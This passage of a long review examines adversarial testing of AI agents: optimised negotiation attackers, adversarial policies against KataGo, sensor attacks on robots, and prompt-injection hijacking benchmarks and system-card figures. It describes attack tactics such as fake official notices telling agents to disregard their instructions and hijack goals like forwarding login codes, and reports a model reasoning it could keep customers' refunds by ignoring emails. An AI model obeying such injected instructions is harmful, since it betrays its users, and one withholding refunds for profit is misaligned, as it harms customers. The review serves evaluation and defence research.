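These comparisons can't show how much the attacker gained from feedback. The original opponent was an ordinary negotiator rather than an attacker with a fixed list, and it had one set of instructions while the search had up to 60. A fairer control would be to write 60 sets of hostile instructions without feedback and test the best of them. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper on automated attackers (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar comparison for attacks that try to make a model break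 its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attempts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. The result was the opposite against the Gemini detector, so it remains unclear whether feedback helps an attacker in bargaining.

### Probing, anchoring and false promises

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker no list of tactics. After the search, they grouped its messages by similarity and had a language model name the groups. This did not affect the scores.

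The attacker often began with an anchor, an extreme first offer meant to pull later offers towards it. In one example it asked for 76 of the 100 units, then offered a short menu of nearly identical splits. A finding in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why this works. When language models negotiated with each other, opening offers largely determined the agreements they reached, and the parties' preferences mattered much less.

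The attacker also probed for the agent's limit by asking a seller for the lowest price it would take. Probing may contribute less than anchoring. When Cosentino and colleagues told a model what its partner valued, the model described those preferences accurately in its reasoning but did not reliably get a better deal.

In other messages, the attacker made commitments it didn't keep. In the auction, it suggested that both players bid around 15, then bid 20. In the provision-point game, it claimed it could contribute at most 20, but added another 20 when the agent resisted.

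Wang and colleagues emphasise that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics of this sort rather than on prompt injection. But fake official notices look just as important in their examples. In about half of the 21 groups, the attacker impersonates an authority or a technical system, and in the sample messages from six of them it tells the agent to disregard its instructions, strategy or pricing judgement. The claim may still be right, since some groups may contain many more messages than others, but injection was clearly among the profitable tactics. It also appeared in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a large competition between negotiating agents.

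Many of the false notices included the true claim that the agent was taking part in a test. An agent in a real market might find that claim less plausible, but these experiments don't show that it would.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

An agent's exploitability is how much more an opponent optimised against it can earn than a reference opponent does. If $\phi$ is an attacker's strategy, $\Phi$ the attacker class and $\phi_0$ the reference opponent, then the exploitability of agent $\pi$ is

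$$E(\pi) = \sup_{\phi \in \Phi} \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{att}}(\phi, \pi)] - \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{att}}(\phi_0, \pi)]$$

The reference here is GPT-5.2 with its original instructions. The gains of 18.85 to 44.50 estimate lower bounds on $E(\pi)$, because the search tried a few dozen sets of instructions for a single model, and a more profitable opponent may exist. The search can also discard the best instructions it has found, because the paper's pseudocode selects each new pool only from the latest variants, even when an earlier set earned more than anything derived from it.

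Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how far such a search can fall short by training an opponent against a fixed player and comparing its winnings with the exact maximum, in games where the maximum is known. In a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em, the trained opponent won 99% of the maximum against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against a player who matches every bet. An older method with built-in poker knowledge won 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who matches every bet. A tester using only one of these methods would have underestimated how much one of the two players could lose by about a third.

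Their games are zero-sum, so the agent loses whatever the attacker wins. They can therefore measure exploitability against the result a perfect player could guarantee. In Wang and colleagues' games, the most profitable attacker isn't necessarily the most harmful one. An agent talked into contributing 140 to the shared project would lose 70 instead of 30, but the attacker would earn nothing extra. A rival who tricked the agent into bidding 100 for an item worth 30 would make no profit. Training an attacker for profit therefore gives it no incentive to find either attack.

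The rules of a game sometimes limit what an attacker can earn, which gives an upper bound that the search can't provide. Nobody can earn more than 70 in the provision-point game, and the attacker earned exactly 70 against GPT-OSS in all 20 episodes. The estimate of 55.50 for GPT-OSS's exploitability is therefore nearly exact, apart from uncertainty about the reference opponent. The limit in ultimatum bargaining is also 70. The search came close to that against GPT-OSS but reached only 39.10 against GPT-5.2, so the most an attacker could earn against GPT-5.2 may be anywhere from about 39.10 to 70.

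### Rules distilled from lost games

Wang and colleagues then used the attacker's wins to repair the agents. They selected episodes in which the agent had lost money or, in the auction, the attacker had earned at least 25. The agent's own model summarised its recurring mistakes in these episodes as a short list of rules. The researchers placed these rules before the agent's original instructions and left the model's weights unchanged.

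In ultimatum bargaining, this turned every agent's average loss into a gain, ranging from 1.55 for MiniMax to 9.30 for GPT-5.2. The repaired agents still bargained poorly, since an equal split of the 40 would have given them 20. Either the attacker kept most of the 40, or fewer episodes ended in a deal. Average surpluses also became positive in the trade and provision-point games, and the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any auction.

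Instructions also had a limited effect in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which scores an agent from 0 to 1 by the share of the available surplus it wins for its user. In price negotiations, the agents usually closed a deal but won a share close to zero. Explicitly telling them to pursue the best outcome for the user helped GPT-5.4 the most, and raised its score by only 0.12.

In nearly all the losses outside the auction, the agent accepted a deal that left it worse off than no deal. Wang and colleagues don't report testing an agent told only to refuse such deals, so it's unclear how much the examples of lost games added.

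A developer could also enforce the rule in code. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code calculates every number and the language model only writes the messages. In ultimatum bargaining, such code could reject any share below 30, whatever the attacker said about the meaning of the numbers. The agent could then never lose money, and no attacker could earn more than 40. The same rule wouldn't help in the auction, where the agent's mistake is to bid too little.

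### The missing second attack

Wang and colleagues measured these improvements against the same opponent that had produced the lost games, so the results show that the rules work against attacks the agent has already suffered. A new search might find instructions that get around the rules, and the repaired agents' worst-case surplus could therefore be well below the 1.55 to 9.30 reported.

The paper mentions preliminary evidence that most repaired agents continued to do well against newly optimised attackers, but that a minority needed more rounds of attack and repair. It gives no figures, so the size of the remaining losses is unknown.

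Those figures would be useful because a defence trained against some attacks may remain vulnerable to others. The defence that He and colleagues trained on adaptive attacks became more vulnerable to a family of attacks left out of the training. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns they are trained on, and they train attackers and defenders together so that improvements in one push the other to improve. Researchers have also repeatedly attacked and repaired Go programs.

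Training a negotiator instead of adding rules leaves the same gap if the test opponents stay fixed. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer on its payoffs and tested it against sellers who beg, insult or refuse nearly everything. The trained buyer did better than general-purpose models, but nobody had optimised the sellers against it.

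Rules drawn from past losses are also likely to miss unfamiliar tactics. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, generated about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects as remote from trade as Soviet history. A buyer used them to negotiate for coffee beans that the seller valued at $4 each. In one, the buyer claimed that its payment software was mathematically unable to go above $3. GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of interactions, compared with none of 1,000 games without these strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of interactions and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

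This fixed attack set, scored in money, still caused losses. But the rates are averages over a long list of strategies. If a few of them account for most of GPT-5's losses, an attacker who identified them could do far more damage than 0.5% suggests. Huang and colleagues also report that models generally resisted anchoring and appeals to authority, which worked well for Wang and colleagues' attacker. The models and games differed, and a search that keeps only profitable wording will find versions of a familiar tactic that work better than a typical example.

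### What a payoff leaves out

Twenty episodes are enough to measure a large effect of one chosen opponent, but not how much the result would vary if the search ran again and chose a different one. One of the paper's tests of the repaired agents gives a p-value of about $10^{-298}$, apparently because the repaired Qwen got the same result in every episode. The test provides hardly any evidence about other opponents, even though its evidence about this pairing is overwhelming. Wang and colleagues also excluded episodes in which a player produced an invalid action, although an attacker may do real harm by confusing an agent into malfunctioning.

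The games are much simpler than most commercial dealings. They have two players, known payoffs and one number to settle, and neither side has a reputation to lose. Wang and colleagues suggest applying the same method to web agents that can transfer money and coding agents that can run up computing bills, where losses would still be easy to count. The harm from leaked medical records is harder to express in money, and Microsoft notes that a single score may not be enough to judge tasks such as drafting a sensitive message.

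Even where a payoff exists, it doesn't show whether the agent was skilled or lucky. An agent that accepts the first offer will do well if the offer happens to be good, so Microsoft also compares each of the agent's steps with what a simple, sensible negotiator would have done. In about 90% of price negotiations, three of the four models tested followed a reasonable procedure and still got a poor result. The fourth, GPT-4.1, followed a poor procedure and got a poor result in 95%.

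Profit also leaves out harm to anyone whose losses don't enter the score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses. Claude Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could keep the money by not answering refund emails, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so. In a test based on profit alone, the unpaid refunds would raise Opus 5's score.

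## Trained opponents against Go programs and control policies

The bargaining attackers differed from ordinary negotiators only in their written instructions. In Go, researchers have instead trained neural networks to beat one particular program, and have trained new ones after the program was repaired. Every game has a winner, so researchers don't need a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded.

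In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when this work began, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores how the game might continue. Its depth is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It learned almost entirely by playing against itself.

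### An opponent that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker can make only legal moves. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see the weights or compute gradients, though anyone who downloads the program can do both.

The attacker is trained much like KataGo, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself, learns only from its own moves, and uses KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. A new network would lose every game against the full program, so training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as the attacker improves.

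The first successful attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stones. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

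A tester with a fixed set of attacks would have stopped after the patch. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found an unrelated weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

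This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the original. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attack took compute equal to 14% of KataGo's by the first estimate and 10% by a later one.

These success rates are for single games played after the attacker has stopped learning, so repeated attempts don't inflate them, as they can inflate a success rate within 800 queries. The attacker did make a huge number of attempts while learning, but it made them against its own copy of the program.

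### Repairs and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after another year of training and also tested two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They gave their attackers the same access as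 before.

The table shows the share of games the attackers won. The last column gives the compute used to train the new attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

| Defence | Original cyclic attacker | New attacker, 4,096 visits | New attacker, 65,536 visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0% | 47% | – | 13% |
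| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | 0% | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | a few percent | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% is high because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the attacker's compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo. The extra training took about 410 GPU-days.

Expressing an attack's compute as a share of the victim's training compute is useful because anyone who uses as much compute as the developer can train an equally strong program and win half the games. An attack is therefore interesting only if it uses much less compute than that or wins much more often. But the share can fall even when the attack uses more compute. The attacker of May 2024 used 3,671 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original, and its share was lower only because KataGo had trained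 for longer.

The nine rounds also produced some misleadingly good results. Each repaired program beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly even against the programs they were trained to beat, which made those programs look robust until the final attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three weak attackers had got stuck in training.

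They also trained an attacker that had seen none of the intermediate rounds. Trained with less than 5% of the compute used for the defended program, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A tester with only this attacker would have thought that deeper search solved the problem, but the final attacker from the nine rounds won 59% at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds also weakened the defended program in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at equal search.

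Most of the successful attackers exploited rings, though the stones inside or around them differed. Tseng and colleagues found one new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. That attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer warns against giving too much weight to the particular variant that one attacker happens to find.

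The repairs did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so searches that need less computing might help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't train an opponent but looks for situations in which a policy errs.

The attack on the May 2024 network seems to be the latest published test of KataGo's defences, so the robustness of its current networks is an open question. The pattern has since appeared outside Go, in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), which covers eight generations of attack and repair on a driving system and a humanoid robot. New attacks defeated earlier defences, repairs recovered some robustness, and some failures persisted. Each system had only one run, so the order of events could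 easily differ in another. The humanoid test sensibly leaves out attacks that don't disrupt the undefended robot.

### Why playing strength said so little

KataGo's playing strength is in effect an average of its results against the opponents it usually plays. An opponent it never plays doesn't affect that average, however badly KataGo would do against it, but still counts towards the worst case.

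The cyclic attacker is an opponent of this kind. It plays so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of strength can represent this circle. Some researchers had expected such circles to become rare among very strong players, and in theory an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's training did not produce such a strategy. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents as strong as itself may never need to explore the positions where it fails.

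More search makes a program stronger against everyone, but it helped far less against this attacker. Increasing search from 4,096 to ten million visits, a 2,400-fold increase, lowered the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%.

Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without help from a computer.

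### Attacks on what a robot senses

Control policies, which turn a robot's sensor readings into movements, usually face a different attacker in these tests. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained policies for simulated robots, including a two-legged walker. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, so a low return means the robot did badly.

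The attacker can't push the robot or change its motors. It can only falsify the readings. If $s_i$ is the true value of reading $i$, the policy receives $\tilde s_i$, where

$$|\tilde s_i - s_i| \le \epsilon$$

for every reading at every step. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.05 for the walker. The policy chooses its action from the false readings, but the robot moves from its true position. Each poor action then affects where the next step begins, so an attacker that plans ahead can do more damage than one that only tries to spoil the current action.

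The paper uses three attacks that learn to plan ahead. Robust SARSA learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, then chooses false readings that make the victim policy take actions with low predicted reward. SA-RL trains an attacking policy that outputs the false readings directly and whose reward is the negative of the victim's. PA-AD trains an attacking policy to choose a harmful action, then uses the victim's gradients to find false readings that push the victim towards it. SA-RL and PA-AD attackers each train for two million steps, the same number as the victim.

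The table gives the walker's return without an attack and its lowest return under each kind of attacker. Advis, the paper's own defence, uses ordinary training runs to estimate how the policy would do under attack.

| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
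| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |

As in Go, performance without an attack predicted robustness poorly. WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack, as it also did on a simulated cheetah. The choice of attack mattered as much as the choice of defence. Testing PA-ATLA only with SA-RL would have given a return of 4,701, nearly three times its return under Robust SARSA.

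### The strongest attacker differs from one defence to the next

For each kind of attack, the result also depends on training settings, such as how fast the attacker learns and how much it explores. Andam and colleagues therefore tried every combination of settings on a grid. For PA-AD, they tried 432 combinations with three random seeds each, or 1,296 attackers. They also trained 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers, for a total of 2,328 per agent. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

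Researchers tested whether an attack could be tuned once and its settings reused against other defences. They ran the 432 combinations of PA-AD settings against six defences and listed the most damaging 5% for each, about 22 combinations. They then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on either. The lists had little overlap, and settings that produced a strong attacker against one defence often produced a weak one against another.

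The paper doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that each defence gives the attacker a different learning problem. If a small error makes the robot fall, the attacker soon finds out what works, and fast learning may help. A steadier robot may give the attacker almost no signal until it has explored for a long time, and a fast learner may settle on a useless habit before then. The attackers that got stuck against the repaired Go programs may have had a similar problem.

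Luck probably accounts for some of the difference. Two training runs with identical settings can produce attackers of unequal strength, so the top 22 might change even if the defence stayed the same. Comparing the top 22 from two seeds against the same defence would show how much overlap to expect. Whatever the cause, a tester who reuses the settings that worked best against an earlier defence will probably underestimate the damage to a new one.

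### Mean, minimum and conditional value at risk

A tester who runs thousands of attackers against each agent has to summarise the results, but the mean and the median can both hide severe failures. Against the 432 PA-AD attackers, one of five agents never had a return near zero. Both measures ranked a different agent first, even though some attackers had reduced its return almost to zero.

Andam and colleagues recommend the minimum and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst part of the results. Sort the returns against $n$ attackers from lowest to highest, $R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(n)}$, and let $m = \alpha n$ be the number in the worst fraction $\alpha$. Then

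$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{(i)}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the mean, and at $m = 1$ it is the minimum.

Suppose 20 attackers each face the same two agents, A and B. Agent A gets a return of 0 against one attacker, 1,000 against another and 5,000 against the remaining 18. Agent B gets 2,000 against two attackers and 3,000 against the remaining 18.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
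|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,550 | 2,900 |
| Median | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% (two attackers) | 500 | 2,000 |
| CVaR, worst 20% (four attackers) | 2,750 | 2,500 |

B is better on the minimum and the 10% tail, and A is better on every other measure. The walker results include a real example of such a split: Advis has the higher CVaR up to $\alpha = 0.02$, and SA-Reg has the higher CVaR above that. If the curve pools all 2,328 attackers, the ranking changes once the average includes more than about the 47 most damaging ones.

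### Which summary to report

The minimum is the natural summary if the attacker can practise on a copy of the agent, since that attacker will keep the best attack it finds. But the minimum depends on how many attackers the tester tried. If 1% of attackers can cripple an agent, a pool of 30 has a 26% chance of containing one, and a pool of 2,328 is almost certain to. Of two equally vulnerable agents, the one tested with 30 attackers will usually look safer. Andam and colleagues saw this effect when they drew 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings for Robust SARSA. Larger samples came closer to the strongest attacker on the full grid, but none beat it.

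CVaR is less sensitive to a single extreme result, but it depends on the other attackers in the pool. Adding 20 ineffective attackers to the example, against each of which A scores 5,000 and B scores 3,000, increases the worst 10% from two attackers to four. CVaR rises from 500 to 2,750 for A and from 2,000 to 2,500 for B. This ranks A above B, although neither agent has changed and the pool still contains every dangerous attacker. The minimum stays at 0 for A and 2,000 for B.

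For this reason, $\alpha$ isn't quite the measure of risk tolerance that the paper takes it to be. In finance, the worst 5% refers to outcomes that together have a 5% chance of happening. Here it refers to 5% of a grid of learning rates and similar settings, and nobody expects real attackers to choose evenly from a grid. CVaR is still useful for comparing agents that faced the same pool. The minimum is a better estimate of the worst case, provided the tester reports the number of attackers and how the minimum fell as that number grew.

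Even the minimum in these results leaves out the worst episodes, because each attacker's score is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which discards the best and worst quarters. An attacker that made the robot fall in one episode out of five could leave that score unchanged. The agents also had an advantage, because the researchers chose each defence's final settings by how well the agents did against the full set of attackers, then reported results against the same set. Training new attackers against the chosen agents, as Tseng and colleagues did with their repaired Go program, would give a fairer estimate.

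There is also a case for not choosing an agent by its minimum at all. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that policies built for the strongest attack do needlessly badly when attacks are weak or absent, as they may be if an attacker first has to break into well-protected sensors. Their agent holds a small set of policies and, after each episode, shifts towards those that have earned more. With $N$ policies, $T$ episodes and a maximum return of $H$, its expected average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

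$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{T}}$$

For five policies this is 18% of the maximum return after 1,000 episodes and under 6% after 10,000. Like the standard regret that Arora and colleagues criticised, the guarantee treats the sequence of attacks as fixed, so it doesn't account for how an attacker would have reacted to a different policy. It also gives little protection in the first few episodes, or against an attack that defeats every policy in the set.

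## Agent hijacking tests by governments and developers

Training a new attacker against each opponent, as the Go researchers did, is expensive. Governments and AI companies have many agents to test, so they also ask people to write attacks, and they reuse attacks from earlier tests. Their main concern is agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

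### Better attacks and more attempts

A US government test from January 2025 measured the effect of better attacks separately from the effect of more attempts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now publishes the test under its own name, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted the standard attacks in AgentDojo.

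CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of user requests from AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on requests they had set aside. The strongest standard attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about where an agent is deployed.

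AgentDojo allows each attack one attempt per case, so both figures are single-attempt rates, and the whole increase comes from the change of attack. The red-teamers adapted their attack beforehand and then kept it fixed. The 81% therefore measures how often the finished attack works and excludes failed attempts made while developing it.

In a second experiment, CAISI kept the attacks fixed and varied the number of attempts. The experiment covered five malicious tasks: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, forwarding a login code, sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting large files before demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25.

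The attacks didn't change between attempts, so these 23 points come entirely from chance variation in the agent's behaviour. The two increases can't be added because each experiment averaged over its own set of tasks.

If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. In some cases the agent must have resisted nearly every attempt, so repeating the attack helped little. An attacker who rewrote the attack might have done better in those cases.

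CAISI also warns against relying on the average. The harmless email and the malicious program count equally towards the 57%, although the program could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The malicious program task also had a high success rate. Attempts to steal the files succeeded much less often, but a successful theft would do great damage, so the low rate is no reason to ignore it.

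### A competition with 464 attackers

A small team of government red-teamers can try only a limited number of ideas. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with government institutes and several AI developers, and the prizes totaled $40,000.

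Each scenario placed the agent partway through a task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The participant controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use its tools several times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

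Participants could read the agent's response, revise the attack and try again from the same starting point. Much as in Security Arena, the agent started each attempt in a fresh session against people who learned from their failures.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises that every model failed at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 0.5%. But participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or over a third. They hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate per attempt, read alone, would make Opus 4.5 seem nearly immune.

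The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had learned steadily, the curve should have become steeper. It did for a few models, possibly when someone found a strategy that worked and reused it elsewhere. But participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, so they could have learned a good deal on the harder ones even though the overall rate stayed steady.

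Participants also varied widely in skill. One of them used a single template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, to make 63 nearly identical successful attacks. These worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, several models might have looked safer.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, because participants knew more about the agent than most real attackers would. For attackers with that knowledge, the rates are only a lower bound on the worst-case risk. In *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), OpenAI reports that it later tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a replica of the competition, using scenarios left out of its training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI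 made this comparison itself, and GPT-5.1 was added to the competition late, so people had less time with it than with most other models. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that hundreds of motivated people can miss most of the attacks a stronger attacker would find.

### Turning winning attacks into a fixed benchmark

After the competition, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, which they replayed against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5.

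These rates are higher than in the competition because the file contains only attacks that have worked on at least one model. But the attacker no longer adapts. When an attack on Opus 4.5 failed during the competition, the participant could read the response and change the wording. In the replay, the program records the failure and tries the next saved attack, which may have been written for a very different model. A replay therefore measures how many weaknesses the tested model shares with the models that people attacked, and will probably miss any weakness that it alone has. Jain and colleagues found the same limitation when their saved message sequences mostly failed on other models.

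Attacks on the strongest models are the most useful for testing new ones, but the benchmark has very few. Only 44 of its 2,679 attacks came from attempts on Opus 4.5. These 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time when replayed on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks on weaker models will make any strong new model look robust.

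Models that took part in the competition are also at a disadvantage in the replay compared with models released later, because some of the saved attacks were originally found on them. The 2.5% rate for Opus 4.5 corresponds to about 67 successful attacks, at least 22 of which were among the 44 originally found on that model. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would have been 1.7% or less.

Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition and update the benchmark every quarter. Developers now report results on a later edition, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from early 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, this edition has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. Selecting attacks that transfer makes the test harder for a new model but discards attacks that exploit a weakness only one model has. Participants had attacked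 Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that supplied these attacks, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's score isn't directly comparable with the others.

### What "within k attempts" means in a system card

System cards increasingly give the probability that an attacker succeeds within $k$ attempts. When the attacks come from a file, there is no attacker making decisions, and the figure describes someone who picks $k$ saved attacks at random. Suppose a scenario has $n$ saved attacks, of which $c$ work on the tested model. The chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one that works is

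$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The overall benchmark result is then the average over scenarios. The IPI benchmark has about 40 attacks per scenario. If exactly one of 40 works, an attacker that learns nothing from a failure except not to repeat that attack has a 2.5% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 37.5% chance with fifteen.

Other figures come from automated attackers that actually make $k$ attempts. The table compares the reported rates with those given by the repetition formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark grew out of the competition that Zou and colleagues ran in 2025. Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan.

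| Model and test | Single attempt | Attempts | Reported success | Repetition formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Shade, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67.5% |
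| Claude Opus 4.6, Shade, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

Every reported rate is lower than the rate the formula gives because scenarios differ in difficulty. In Opus 5's test with a graphical interface, for example, all the successful attempts came from a single scenario out of 14.

For the same reason, the table can't show whether adapting helped an attacker. Shade may not have done worse than repetition, even though its 78.6% is far below the formula's result. Kramár and colleagues could compare adaptation with repetition for the Gemini detector because they applied the formula to each request separately. Others could do the same here if a developer published success rates by scenario.

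Shade's single-attempt figure of 17.8% must be an average over many attempts per scenario, because one attempt at each of the 14 scenarios would give a multiple of 1/14, or about 7%. The figure therefore already includes the effect of whatever Shade learned during those attempts. In the later card, Anthropic labels the equivalent figure as the share of all attempts that succeeded.

The lowest rates may depend on very few successes. If Gray Swan ran each of the 1,130 IPI attacks once, about two worked on Opus 5, given its 0.2% rate. With 40 attacks per scenario, two successes would give a rate of 2.2% to 2.7% within fifteen attempts, close to the reported 2.0%. In that case, one more success would have raised Opus 5's single-attempt rate by half, and about four more attacks would have worked on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 5. Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is much more secure, since Sol's 3.1% rate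 would mean about 35 successes. Sol's single-attempt rate is also higher than Opus 5's 2.0% rate within fifteen attempts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as success rates for "very strong" prompt injections, but these figures probably come from a test that also included jailbreaks and attacks by the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has two ART charts, one for injections hidden in outside material and one that adds those other attacks. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 puts Opus 4.5 at only 16.5% within 100 attempts on hidden injections alone, after Gray Swan corrected errors in the grading. The 16.5% is more relevant to an operator worried about poisoned web pages, and the 63.0% to one whose own users may be hostile.

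### Which attackers adapt to the tested model

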